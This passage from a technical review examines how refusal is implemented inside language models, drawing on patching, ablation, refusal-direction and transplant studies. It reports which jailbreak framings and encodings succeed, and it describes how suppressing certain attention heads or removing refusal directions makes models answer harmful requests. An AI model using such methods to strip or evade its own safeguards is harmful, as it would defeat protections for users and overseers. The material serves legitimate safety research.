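The second column of the table comes from activation patching, a way to find out which parts of a model affect a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic procedure. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on a different prompt, replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and looks at how the output changes. Unlike ablation, patching changes only what differs between the two prompts.

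Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They took activations from the harmless prompt and inserted them into the run on the harmful one. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the model's score for the likeliest refusal token minus its score for the likeliest compliance token. The effect of a component is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}$$

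Suppose $\mathcal{L}$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one. If patching an MLP lowers it from 4 to −1, the effect is $(-1-4)/(-6-4) = 0.5$, so the MLP supported refusal. If patching a head raises it from 4 to 7, the effect is $(7-4)/(-6-4) = -0.3$, so the head suppressed refusal.

Patching every head exactly would be slow, so the researchers first patched whole layers and kept the five with the largest effects. Within those layers, they estimated each component's effect from a gradient, then patched the MLPs and the highest-ranked heads exactly. The estimate sometimes had the wrong sign, so an important head could have ranked low and never been patched exactly.

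This direction of patching shows whether a component is necessary for refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can miss components with backups. If either of two heads is enough to trigger a refusal, patching one doesn't stop the refusal, because the other still works. They also warn that the results apply only to the kind of prompts tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and method can change the conclusion.

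### Heads or MLPs

Of the nine models, only the Llama model trained with supervised fine-tuning had an attention head as the component with the largest effect. That head worked against refusal (−0.33). The same head had a weaker effect in the Llama models trained for reasoning (−0.20) and with ORPO (−0.15). In the reasoning model, an MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect (+0.90), while in the ORPO model several MLPs shared the effect.

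Gemma's components had similar effects to one another after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47. Nguyen and colleagues call this redundant encoding, but it looks more like the reverse. Patching one component of a redundant system should do little because the others can compensate. Here each patch removed about a quarter of the difference or more, so refusal seems to have depended on all of these components working together. The effects were more uneven in Gemma's reasoning model, where one MLP was at −0.44, another was at +0.25, and all the tested heads were close to zero.

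Qwen's refusals depended mainly on MLPs after all three kinds of training. After ORPO, for example, its strongest head had an effect of +0.19, compared with +0.48 for its strongest MLP. An analysis of attention patterns would therefore miss much of what drives these refusals.

The rankings were not equally reliable. Resampling the prompt pairs gave an average rank correlation with the original order of 0.93 for Gemma's reasoning model but only 0.45 and 0.39 for its supervised and ORPO models. Low correlations are unsurprising when many components have similar effects, but they mean that little can be concluded from which component ranks first in those two models.

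### Does the structure predict which attacks succeed?

StrongREJECT includes plain requests and six kinds of attack, with 60 prompts in each class. Some attacks are semantic and change the framing, for instance by asking for a role play, a cheerful answer or an encyclopedia article. Two others encode the request by substituting letters or removing vowels.

The supervised Llama model was most vulnerable to framing. Role play succeeded 65% of the time and the cheerful framing 56.7%, while the remaining attacks succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time. Gemma's supervised model was similar, with framing attacks succeeding 50% to 60% of the time. Reasoning training reduced these rates to about 10% to 20%, and ORPO blocked nearly all attacks in both models. Qwen resisted framing better but was weaker against encoding. Even after ORPO, 18.3% of the prompts without vowels succeeded.

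Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to where refusal is located in the model. In their view, attention heads are sensitive to wording, so models that concentrate refusal in heads are vulnerable to reframing, while models that rely on MLPs are more vulnerable to encoding attacks.

The paper's measurements don't fit this explanation well. Gemma's supervised model did not concentrate refusal in attention heads, and its top-ranked component was an MLP, yet framing attacks worked about as well on it as on Llama. Gemma's ORPO model had the same uniform structure, but its attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 0.0%, compared with 31.0% for the supervised model.

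Llama's supervised model has a dominant head, but that head suppresses refusal. This could well make the model easier to attack, but that explanation differs from one in which refusal itself depends on fragile heads. The researchers tried to test the head by steering it directly, but the test failed because the intervention disrupted the model's text even at zero strength.

Qwen's pattern was largely present before fine-tuning. The starting model had an attack success rate above 70% on both encoding attacks, but only 33.3% (140 successes) over all 420 prompts. At least 84 of those successes came from the two encoding attacks, so at most 56 came from the other 300 prompts, a rate under 19%. The starting Llama and Gemma models had much higher overall rates, at 65.5% and 72.1%. Differences in how well the models read encoded text could also matter, since a model can't comply with a request it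 can't decode.

The patching experiment used only plain requests, so it could not show which components failed when a prompt contained a role play or an encoding. Patching between successful and unsuccessful versions of the same attack would be a better test, as would predicting the attack results for a new model from its circuit before running the attacks. A partial match is weak evidence because it comes from nine fine-tuned models in three families, and the explanation was developed after the results were known.

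The attack results also undermine the claim that behavioural tests would miss these weaknesses, because StrongREJECT is a behavioural test. A single average can hide them, though. Qwen's ORPO model had an overall attack success rate of 3.8%, or 16 successes, 11 of them from the prompts without vowels. Splitting the results by attack type revealed this without any internal measurement.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also distinguished training methods by behaviour alone. They fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks with six training objectives and tested them with five StrongREJECT attacks. Attack success rates were similar after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training but diverged with larger training budgets. On maths, ORPO had the lowest rate, 8.7% after 800,000 tokens. The comparison between methods is again confounded, because ORPO and DPO learned from unsafe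 answers as rejected examples. Still, it shows that ordinary attack tests can detect differences between methods if the training runs are long enough.

Nguyen and colleagues' narrower finding, that training methods change how a model computes refusal, is more convincing. Although supervised and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning used the same prompts, the largest effect in Llama moved from an attention head to an MLP. It is much less clear how this change affects safety. After reasoning training, the strongest component promoted refusal in Llama but suppressed it in Gemma and Qwen, yet all three models had StrongREJECT rates between 4.3% and 7.9%. Measurement might explain some of the difference in sign, because Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before every answer and the researchers had to remove it to identify refusals.

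### How far the refusal subspace moves

The size of an internal change may be more informative than its location. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction during instruction training and found that it drifted in three models, most strongly at the start. The paper speculates that this drift is one cause of lost safety.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, compared internal drift with attack results in Mistral-7B. They trained one copy on ordinary conversations and another on the same conversations plus R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), an adversarial training method in which an automated attack keeps updating a pool of harmful prompts while the model learns to refuse them. Both runs trained adapters on only the query, key, value and output matrices, so every internal change began in the attention heads.

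At several checkpoints, Lan and colleagues calculated refusal directions, again as differences between average states, at five token positions in each of many layers. They stacked these differences as the rows of a matrix. If $\sigma_i$ are its singular values and $q_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ are their shares of the total, the effective rank is

$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right)$$

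Effective rank is the exponential of the same entropy that describes attention weights. It equals 1 if all the differences lie along one direction and 2 if two directions contribute equally. A 95% to 5% split between two directions gives 1.22. In both runs it stayed between 1.23 and 1.27, so R2D2 did not make the model safer by adding many new refusal directions.

The effective rank here describes how similar the average difference is across layers and positions. Because the rows are averages over prompts, they could hide differences in direction between individual harmful prompts.

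To measure drift, the researchers compared the subspace spanned by the three strongest directions at a checkpoint with the corresponding subspace at an earlier reference checkpoint. Principal angles describe how far one subspace has turned from another. The largest angle is 0° when the subspaces are the same and 90° when one contains a direction perpendicular to the whole of the other. At step 500, it was 53.31° after ordinary training and 42.55° after R2D2.

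The behavioural results used attacks that the researchers generated once and replayed on every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, R2D2 | Over-refusal, ordinary | Over-refusal, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 64.0% | 0% | 28.4% | 100% |
| Step 50 | 50.5% | 0% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Step 100 | 57.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| Step 250 | 58.8% | 3.5% | 7.6% | 66.4% |
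| Step 500 | 57.8% | 25.0% | 7.6% | 22.8% |

At step 500, the ordinary model had drifted further than the R2D2 model and was less robust. This contradicts the idea that a larger rotation means stronger refusal, though it could still fit the guess that drift causes damage. However, drift was measured from step 5 for ordinary training and from step 30 for R2D2. By step 30 the R2D2 model was already refusing everything, so its measured drift leaves out the period in which it learned to do so. From a common starting point, R2D2 might have moved further.

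Comparing each model with a reference checkpoint from its own run avoids this problem. The ordinary model had rotated by 53.31°, and its attack success rate had fallen by about 6 points. The R2D2 model had rotated less, by 42.55°, but its attack success rate had risen by 25 points. With one model and one random seed for each method, this is only a counterexample, but it rules out a simple rule that more drift means more damage.

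There is a mathematical reason to expect such cases, because the same rotation can accompany either a weaker or a stronger signal. Suppose later layers decide whether to refuse from the strength of a signal along one direction, and the signal rotates by 40°. If nothing else changes, its strength along that direction falls to $\cos 40° = 0.77$ of the original. If the signal also doubles in length, its strength rises to 1.53 times the original. If it doubles in length and the later layers rotate with it, its strength rises to twice the original.

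The largest principal angle may also come from a direction that accounts for little of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In both runs, the strongest direction accounted for at least 95% of the total, leaving at most 5% for the other two directions in the comparison. A large rotation in either of those two would still raise the reported angle.

At step 50, attacks on the R2D2 model had a low success rate, but the model gave no helpful answer to any of 60 harmless prompts. By step 500, it gave at least a partly helpful answer to 86.7% of them, but it was vulnerable again. An attack rebuilt for that checkpoint succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the replayed version. The researchers did not rebuild attacks for the ordinary model, so the size of R2D2's remaining advantage is unknown.

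Removing the measured subspace also had opposite effects on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, at different stages. At step 50, removing the three strongest directions at the selected layer ended over-refusal, but only because every answer became empty or nonsensical. At step 500, the same kind of intervention increased over-refusal from 22.8% to 96.8% and cut the replayed attack's success to zero. Removing this refusal-related subspace did not make the model comply at either step.

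*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in guard models, which check whether prompts or answers are safe. After harmless fine-tuning, one model had a drift score of 48.64 and its refusals fell from 85% to 0%, while another had a score of 45.99 and its refusals rose from 5% to 15%. The test had only 20 prompts, so that rise is from one refusal to three. A third model had a much lower drift score, 17.21, but its refusals fell from 35% to 5%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also treats subspace drift as an incomplete measure, because fine-tuning can squeeze the model's response to harmful prompts into a few unstable directions without rotating the subspace far.

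### When adversarial training concentrates refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* uses head dropout, based on the idea that refusal is more robust when more parts of the model contribute to it. Latent adversarial training was a promising way to achieve this. It disturbs the model's internal activations during training in the way that would most increase its errors, and teaches the model to answer correctly anyway.

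Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected these disturbances to disperse refusal. They compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two copies trained further, one with disturbances in the residual stream at layer 4 and the other with disturbances in the input token embeddings. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they calculated how much of the variation in the activation differences lay along the strongest directions.

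They then removed a refusal direction from each model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. They calculated the direction from the model itself, the original chat model, or the latent-trained model.

| Model | Share of two strongest directions | Refusals left, own direction | Refusals left, original's direction | Refusals left, latent-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
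| Original chat model | 49.4% and 4.8% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 43.8% and 4.8% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent-trained | 54% and 20% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Latent training concentrated refusal, with two directions accounting for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model. When each model was attacked using its own refusal direction, the results fitted the theory that spreading refusal across more directions makes it stronger. The embedding-trained model had the smallest share of variation in its strongest direction and kept the most refusals, while the latent-trained model had the largest share and kept the fewest. But the confidence intervals of the latent-trained and original models overlapped, and three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

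The ranking changed when all three models were attacked with the same direction. The latent-trained model kept the most refusals, whether the shared direction came from the original model or from the latent-trained model itself. The latent-trained model's direction was also the most damaging to the other two models. Its poor result against its own direction may therefore reflect how well that direction captures refusal more than how fragile the model is. If an attacker could choose the most damaging direction tested on each model, refusals would fall to 10.8% in the original, 13.7% in the embedding-trained model and 16.9% in the latent-trained one. In this worst case, the latent-trained model, which was the most concentrated, was also the most robust, although its interval overlapped with the embedding-trained model's.

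Whether latent training concentrated refusal depends on the measure. It put more of refusal into two directions but made refusal less dominated by a single one. The strongest direction was about ten times as important as the next one in the original model, and only about three times as important in the latent-trained model. None of these tests used jailbreak prompts, and the results apply to someone who can alter the model's activations.

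### The same prompts with different refusals

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found better evidence for spreading refusal out, using a much more tightly controlled experiment. Labunets trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to refuse the same 40 chemistry questions in every run, and varied only the number of different words that began the refusals, from 1 to 16.

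The mathematics of training suggests why this should matter. At the last layer, the gradient for an example whose refusal begins with token $r$ is

$$g_i = -w_r + W p_i$$

where $w_r$ is the output vector of that token, $W$ contains the output vectors of all tokens and $p_i$ contains the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", then every example pushes the model's activations towards the same vector. With varied openings, the examples push in different directions.

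Labunets measured the spread with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It is 1 if every prompt produces a difference along the same direction, and it rises as more directions contribute. More varied openings raised the stable rank, and removing a single refusal direction then eliminated fewer refusals. To keep the comparison fair, Labunets tested each run at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions.

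This result supports the idea that spreading refusal across several directions protects against the removal of a single one. The geometry nearly implies this, since each direction accounts for less of the whole when there are more of them. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, and the result comes from harmless questions in one small model.

Stable rank looks less useful as a general guide to robustness when released versions of the same model are compared. The version after supervised fine-tuning lost considerably fewer refusals to the same intervention than later versions trained with preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Yet its refusal directions closely matched those of the final version, and their lengths and stable ranks largely overlapped across layers.

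The starting model can matter as much as the training method. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took one partly trained model and continued its pre-training on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety-related text. Both versions then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The version trained on safety text lost less of its tendency to refuse during DPO, though it had not consistently refused more before DPO. The same pattern appeared when reinforcement learning on a maths task replaced DPO.

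Matched experiments can therefore link a structural change to a training choice, but they don't show that the change always indicates the same thing about robustness. Greater concentration went with weaker refusal in Labunets's experiment, while in Abbas and colleagues' study the relationship depended on which model's refusal direction they removed. To use concentration or drift as a warning sign, a developer would first have to establish whether it goes with stronger or weaker robustness for the particular starting model, training method and kind of attack.

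## Removing and transplanting attention heads

Comparing training methods can show that attention structure and refusals change together, but not that one depends on the other. To test for dependence, researchers take a trained model and switch off a head (ablation) or transplant weights or outputs from another version of the model, then count the refusals again.

### What an ablation can and cannot establish

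If a model stops refusing a request when a researcher switches off (ablates) one head, the model needed that head to refuse that request. A correlation between a metric and refusals can't establish this. But ablation removes the head's output, whereas fine-tuning changes where a head attends or what it copies, usually along with many other parts of the model.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its total refusal signal is above 2. The total is 3, of which one head contributes 1.5. Ablating the head lowers the total to 1.5 and the model complies, so we correctly conclude that the head is necessary. Now suppose fine-tuning instead moves some of the head's attention elsewhere and lowers its contribution to 1. The total is 2.5, and the model still refuses. If the fine-tuning also lowers an MLP's contribution by 0.6, the total is 1.9 and the model complies. The head's pattern changes by the same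 amount in both cases, so knowing which heads are necessary and how their patterns changed would not be enough to predict whether the fine-tuned model will refuse.

Ablation can also mislead researchers about what a head does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that ablation can put a model into internal states that no real text would produce. Refusals might then fail because the model is disrupted, so a good experiment also ablates an equal number of random heads. Conversely, a head that contributes to refusal can seem unimportant because other components make up for its loss.

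### A single head in Llama-2

The best-known ablation result on refusal comes from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. Its Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when one head is disabled. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$,

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = \sum_t p(t \mid q)\, \ln \frac{p(t \mid q)}{p_{-h}(t \mid q)}$$

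where $p$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$, and $p_{-h}$ is the probability without the head. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

The researchers take a large shift as a sign of compliance because an aligned model nearly always begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, but a large shift can also occur when the model still refuses. Suppose a model starts its refusals with "I" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and an ablation swaps the two percentages. The score is 1.76, although the model still always refuses. An ablation that lowers the chance of refusing from 90% to 50% scores only 0.37. Researchers can therefore use the score to find candidate heads, but they have to check the model's answers to show that those heads matter.

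When the highest-scoring head for each request was disabled, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 64% of harmful requests, up from 4%, averaged over three datasets. The share rose from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2. One head accounts for about 0.006% of the model's parameters. Most of Llama-2's 1,024 heads made almost no difference when disabled one at a time.

The researchers disabled a head either by flattening its attention, so that each token attended equally to every token it could read, or by scaling its output down to almost nothing while leaving its attention pattern alone. They searched for important heads both over a whole dataset and separately for each request. The table gives the rise in the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered, averaged over removals of one to five heads.

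| How the heads were chosen | Test set | Attention flattened | Output scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole dataset | MaliciousInstruct | +68 points | +2 points |
| For the whole dataset | JailbreakBench | +63 points | 0 points |
| For each request | MaliciousInstruct | +46 points | +22 points |
| For each request | JailbreakBench | +50 points | +30 points |

The researchers conclude that safety heads work by extracting crucial information from the request, which a head with flat attention cannot do. That may be right, but a flattened head still adds an average over every token it can attend to into the residual stream, so later layers receive a misleading signal rather than none. The comparison also involves mostly different heads, because the ten highest-scoring heads under one method hardly overlapped with the ten under the other.

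Even so, this is some of the better evidence that attention patterns can matter for refusal. It gives little support to metrics that average over a model's heads, because the change was extreme and only a few heads were sensitive to it. Flatter attention in one head could remove most of a fine-tuned model's refusals, while the same change in hundreds of other heads could have no effect on them.

Llama-2-chat and Vicuna also shared many of their highest-scoring heads, whichever way the researchers disabled the heads. The researchers take this to mean that the models' shared pre-training strongly influences which heads matter for safety. But before any ablation, Vicuna answered 27% of the harmful requests and Llama-2-chat only 4%, so models with similar safety heads can still differ in how safe they are.

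In a further test, they put the base model's attention weights into the aligned model and kept everything else. The hybrid remained nearly as safe as the aligned model, even though alignment training must have changed those weights. Cai and colleagues made models safer by training only the query matrices, which shows that changes to attention can be enough to strengthen refusal. In the transplant test, such changes were hardly necessary, so a metric that tracked them would have measured something the model barely needed in order to refuse.

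### Heads that stay active when an attack succeeds

A jailbreak could work by preventing a model from detecting that a request is harmful, or by preventing that detection from triggering a refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found evidence for the second. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat, using pairs in which the model refused a plain harmful request but answered an attack version of it. Of about 10,000 attack samples, only 176 for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2 qualified.

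The researchers traced the refusal direction from the middle layers back through the heads' value and output matrices, and scored how much each head contributed to it at the end of the prompt. They then measured how far a head's scores on two kinds of prompt overlapped:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\, dx$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the distributions of the scores, and the overlap runs from 0 for separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. A head counted as relevant only if its scores on harmful and ordinary requests had an overlap below 0.5. The researchers then sorted the relevant heads by how their scores changed under a successful attack.

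| Kind of head | Contribution to refusal under attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-salient | similar to before | 80 heads | 43 heads |
| Adversarially compromised | weaker | 21 heads | 20 heads |
| Safety-aligned | stronger | 17 heads | 19 heads |

The counts depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, Llama-3 has 7 compromised and 8 safety-aligned heads, and at 0.6 it has 45 and 51. We can be more confident that some heads move in opposite directions than in any particular count of them.

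To test whether the compromised heads affect behaviour, Yin and colleagues suppressed them on plain harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama-3 and 83.7% in Llama-2, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. This intervention was stronger than an ordinary ablation because it pushed the heads' outputs against refusal instead of removing them. They conclude that suppressing these heads is sufficient to produce harmful answers, but do not claim that every real attack works this way. They did not study MLPs.

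Removing the safety-aligned heads during attacks lowered the average strength of refusal-related activity in the later layers by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2, so these heads supply part of the signal that survives an attack. The attacks alone had already reduced the same measure by 28% in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2.

It is also unclear what the safety-aligned heads respond to. They behaved much like the compromised heads on the words of the original harmful request. The two groups differed on the words the attack added, which lowered the compromised heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the safety-aligned heads' scores by about as much. The safety-aligned heads may therefore be reacting to the wording of the jailbreak rather than to the harm in the request. Testing harmless requests in the same attack wording would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the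 ordinary requests used to sort the heads came from Alpaca and had no such wording.

A detector built from a wider set of internal activations gives more direct evidence that the harm signal survives. On WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, Qwen-7B's own refusals, treated as a detector, had an F1 score of 0.483, where 1 is perfect. The detector that used its activations scored 0.907. The activations still contained most of the information needed to separate harmful from harmless prompts, even though the model's refusals often didn't reflect it.

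A model can thus produce harmful output while its safety signals remain intact, so a healthy reading on a structural metric in the middle layers does not imply that the model will refuse. An average over heads could be even less informative. If the metric fell by 1.5 standard deviations in 21 heads, rose by 1.5 in 17 and stayed the same in the rest, its average over the 416 heads that Yin and colleagues examined in Llama-3 would fall by only 0.014 standard deviations, even though the model had gone from refusing to complying.

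### Early heads or middle heads

Researchers have found safety heads in different layers. The most influential single head found with Ships in Llama-2-7B-chat is in one of the first few layers. Yan and colleagues likewise found the most influential refusal heads mainly in the lower layers of Qwen3-4B, and removing them weakened a probe's refusal signal more than removing random heads did. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, which ranks heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction, places the important heads of Llama-2-7B-chat in the middle and upper layers.

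This happens because the scores measure different things, not because the models differ, since two of the studies used the same one. Imagine an early head that marks a request as dangerous by writing to the residual stream at right angles to the refusal direction. A middle head reads the mark and writes a signal of strength 1 along the refusal direction. Their projections are 0 and 1, but removing either head stops the refusal. A ranking by projection would find only the middle head, while ablation could find both and might rank the early head higher if several later heads used its mark.

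Yin and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. More than 60% of the compromised heads they found were in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. A single method therefore found relevant heads at both depths, and the two groups behaved differently under attack. The account is still inferred from separate findings, because none of these studies traced a signal from a particular early head to a particular later one.

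Because of this disagreement, a developer who tried to improve on a whole-model average by monitoring only the safety heads would monitor different heads depending on the method used to identify them. If fine-tuning damaged the early stage, monitoring the middle heads' attention patterns could miss the damage, because those heads might still attend to the same tokens, which would now contain less information for them to copy.

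### Self-repair

*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing the heads that attend most to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) left refusals nearly unchanged. A result like this can mean that the heads do not matter for refusal, or that other components made up for their loss, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual sentences. Sometimes a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. They warn that the more important a component is,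 the more likely the model is to withstand its removal.

Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and general text. They compared a head's direct effect (DE), which is what its output adds straight to the score of the correct next token, with what happens to that score when the head is gone:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly, removing it should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

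Part of the repair comes from the way a transformer rescales the residual stream. Before computing the scores, it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the scale goes up by 2% and the correct token's score is 15, the score gains 0.3 even if no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

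Self-repair is a particular problem for tests that remove heads one at a time. In GPT-2 small, three heads are mainly responsible for naming the person who receives something in a sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

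Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head when the model is intact and each measurement considers one head at a time. While the main head works, the dormant backup outputs zero and removing it changes nothing, as with an irrelevant head. Researchers can distinguish the two only by removing the main head. Two fine-tuned models could therefore score the same on such a metric even though only one had a backup for refusal.

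Researchers still disagree about whether compensation is something that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is already present in the intact model. They weakened a key signal by degrees while four instruction-tuned models judged statements true or false. For most of the later components that they tested (68 of 81), the contribution $E$ to the answer followed a straight line:

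$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

$\lambda$ is the strength of the key signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. If own is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is removed. Someone who saw only those two points might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest, though the tasks and measures differ.

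The dispute matters for fine-tuning because fine-tuning usually weakens a signal rather than eliminating it. If a backup switches on only after a large loss, a moderate change in a head should carry through fully to the output. A counterweight would offset part of even a small change. In the example above, reducing the signal to 0.6 would raise the component's contribution from −1.5 to −0.7, making up for some of the loss. The same change in a head could therefore have quite different effects in two models, depending on the components downstream of it.

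None of these experiments measured refusals, so we know little about how far refusal repairs itself after heads are removed. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which switched off heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, lists self-repair as one limit of the method. The large effects of single heads in Llama-2 show that any repair there is far from complete.

### Transplants between models

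A transplant avoids some of these problems because it replaces a component with a working version from a related model instead of removing it. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matched models without that training. For each test, they selected 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. They scored the transplant by how many of these requests the modified model refused.

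| Safety-trained model | Test set | Refusals with its attention weights | Refusals with its MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with safety training | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with safety training | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with safety training | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

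The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. This agrees with the Llama-2 hybrid that stayed safe with the base model's attention weights, and with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that an MLP usually had the largest effect on refusal. RealSafe's MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The model refused 11 of 30 harmless requests with those weights and none with the attention weights.

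The SGXSTest result for Llama is a reason not to dismiss attention, though. The attention weights alone restored no refusals and the MLP weights alone restored four, but the complete safety-trained model refused all 30 requests. At least 26 refusals therefore needed a combination of weights that neither transplant supplied. Zong and colleagues found other interactions when they transplanted MLPs in blocks of four layers. The block from layers 8 to 11 was the most useful first choice in all six searches, but five of the searches included a step where adding another block reduced refusals.

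Intervening on attention heads worked far better in an August 2026 experiment, which tested bad medical advice rather than refusal. An independent researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give such advice, ran it alongside the clean model on the same question, and copied the outputs of 17 attention heads from the clean model into the fine-tuned one. An AI judge rated the answers to 36 medical questions without being told which model had written each one.

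| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The two transplant results are less contradictory than they look. A head with transplanted weights still takes its input from the residual stream of its new model. A transplanted output, however, reflects the clean model's computation in all earlier layers, including the MLPs. The 17 heads were in layers 12 to 19, so they may have passed on undamaged information from earlier layers rather than being where the fine-tuning did its damage.

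Because the sample is small, with 27 safe answers out of 36, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 86%. The experiment also used only one random seed. A second test on a Llama model raised safe answers from 3 to 19 of 30, but only after the researcher had loosened a setting in the search for heads. The repair was not entirely specific to medicine, since the copied heads also increased the model's preference for the right answer on unrelated multiple-choice science questions, by about half as much as on medical ones.

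### The size of a change and its effect

The medical experiment also tested whether the parts that change most matter most, as many interpretations of structural change assume. The researcher ranked the model's components by how much fine-tuning had altered them and by how much copying each one improved the answers. The rank correlation was −0.167, so the more altered components were, if anything, slightly less useful to copy. However, the search individually tested only the 200 components with the largest changes. If the correlation covers only those, it can't show how they compare with components that changed little.

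Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, examined the same question for attention patterns. They fully fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. For each head, they measured the average KL divergence between its attention weights before and after:

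$$D_h = \underset{\text{texts}}{\text{mean}}\;\;\underset{i}{\text{mean}}\;\sum_{j \le i} P^{h}_{ij} \ln \frac{P^{h}_{ij}}{Q^{h}_{ij}}$$

Here $P^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ before fine-tuning, and $Q^{h}_{ij}$ is the weight afterwards. The inner mean covers the tokens of one text, and the outer mean covers all the test texts. The researchers averaged the result over the heads in each layer, then estimated which components the fine-tuned model relied on for the task. As a check, they disrupted the connections they estimated the model relied on most, which harmed performance much more than disrupting random ones.

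The layers whose attention changed most were not the layers with the most important components, and the two distributions were largely uncorrelated. The amount of change did not predict damage either. In Llama-3.2-1B the average divergence was about 7 to 10, compared with 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. A divergence of 7 is very large, and would result if every token had given all its attention to one earlier token and the fine-tuned model gave that token a weight of about 0.001. Yet in that model, fine-tuning improved how well the internal states predicted the right answers.

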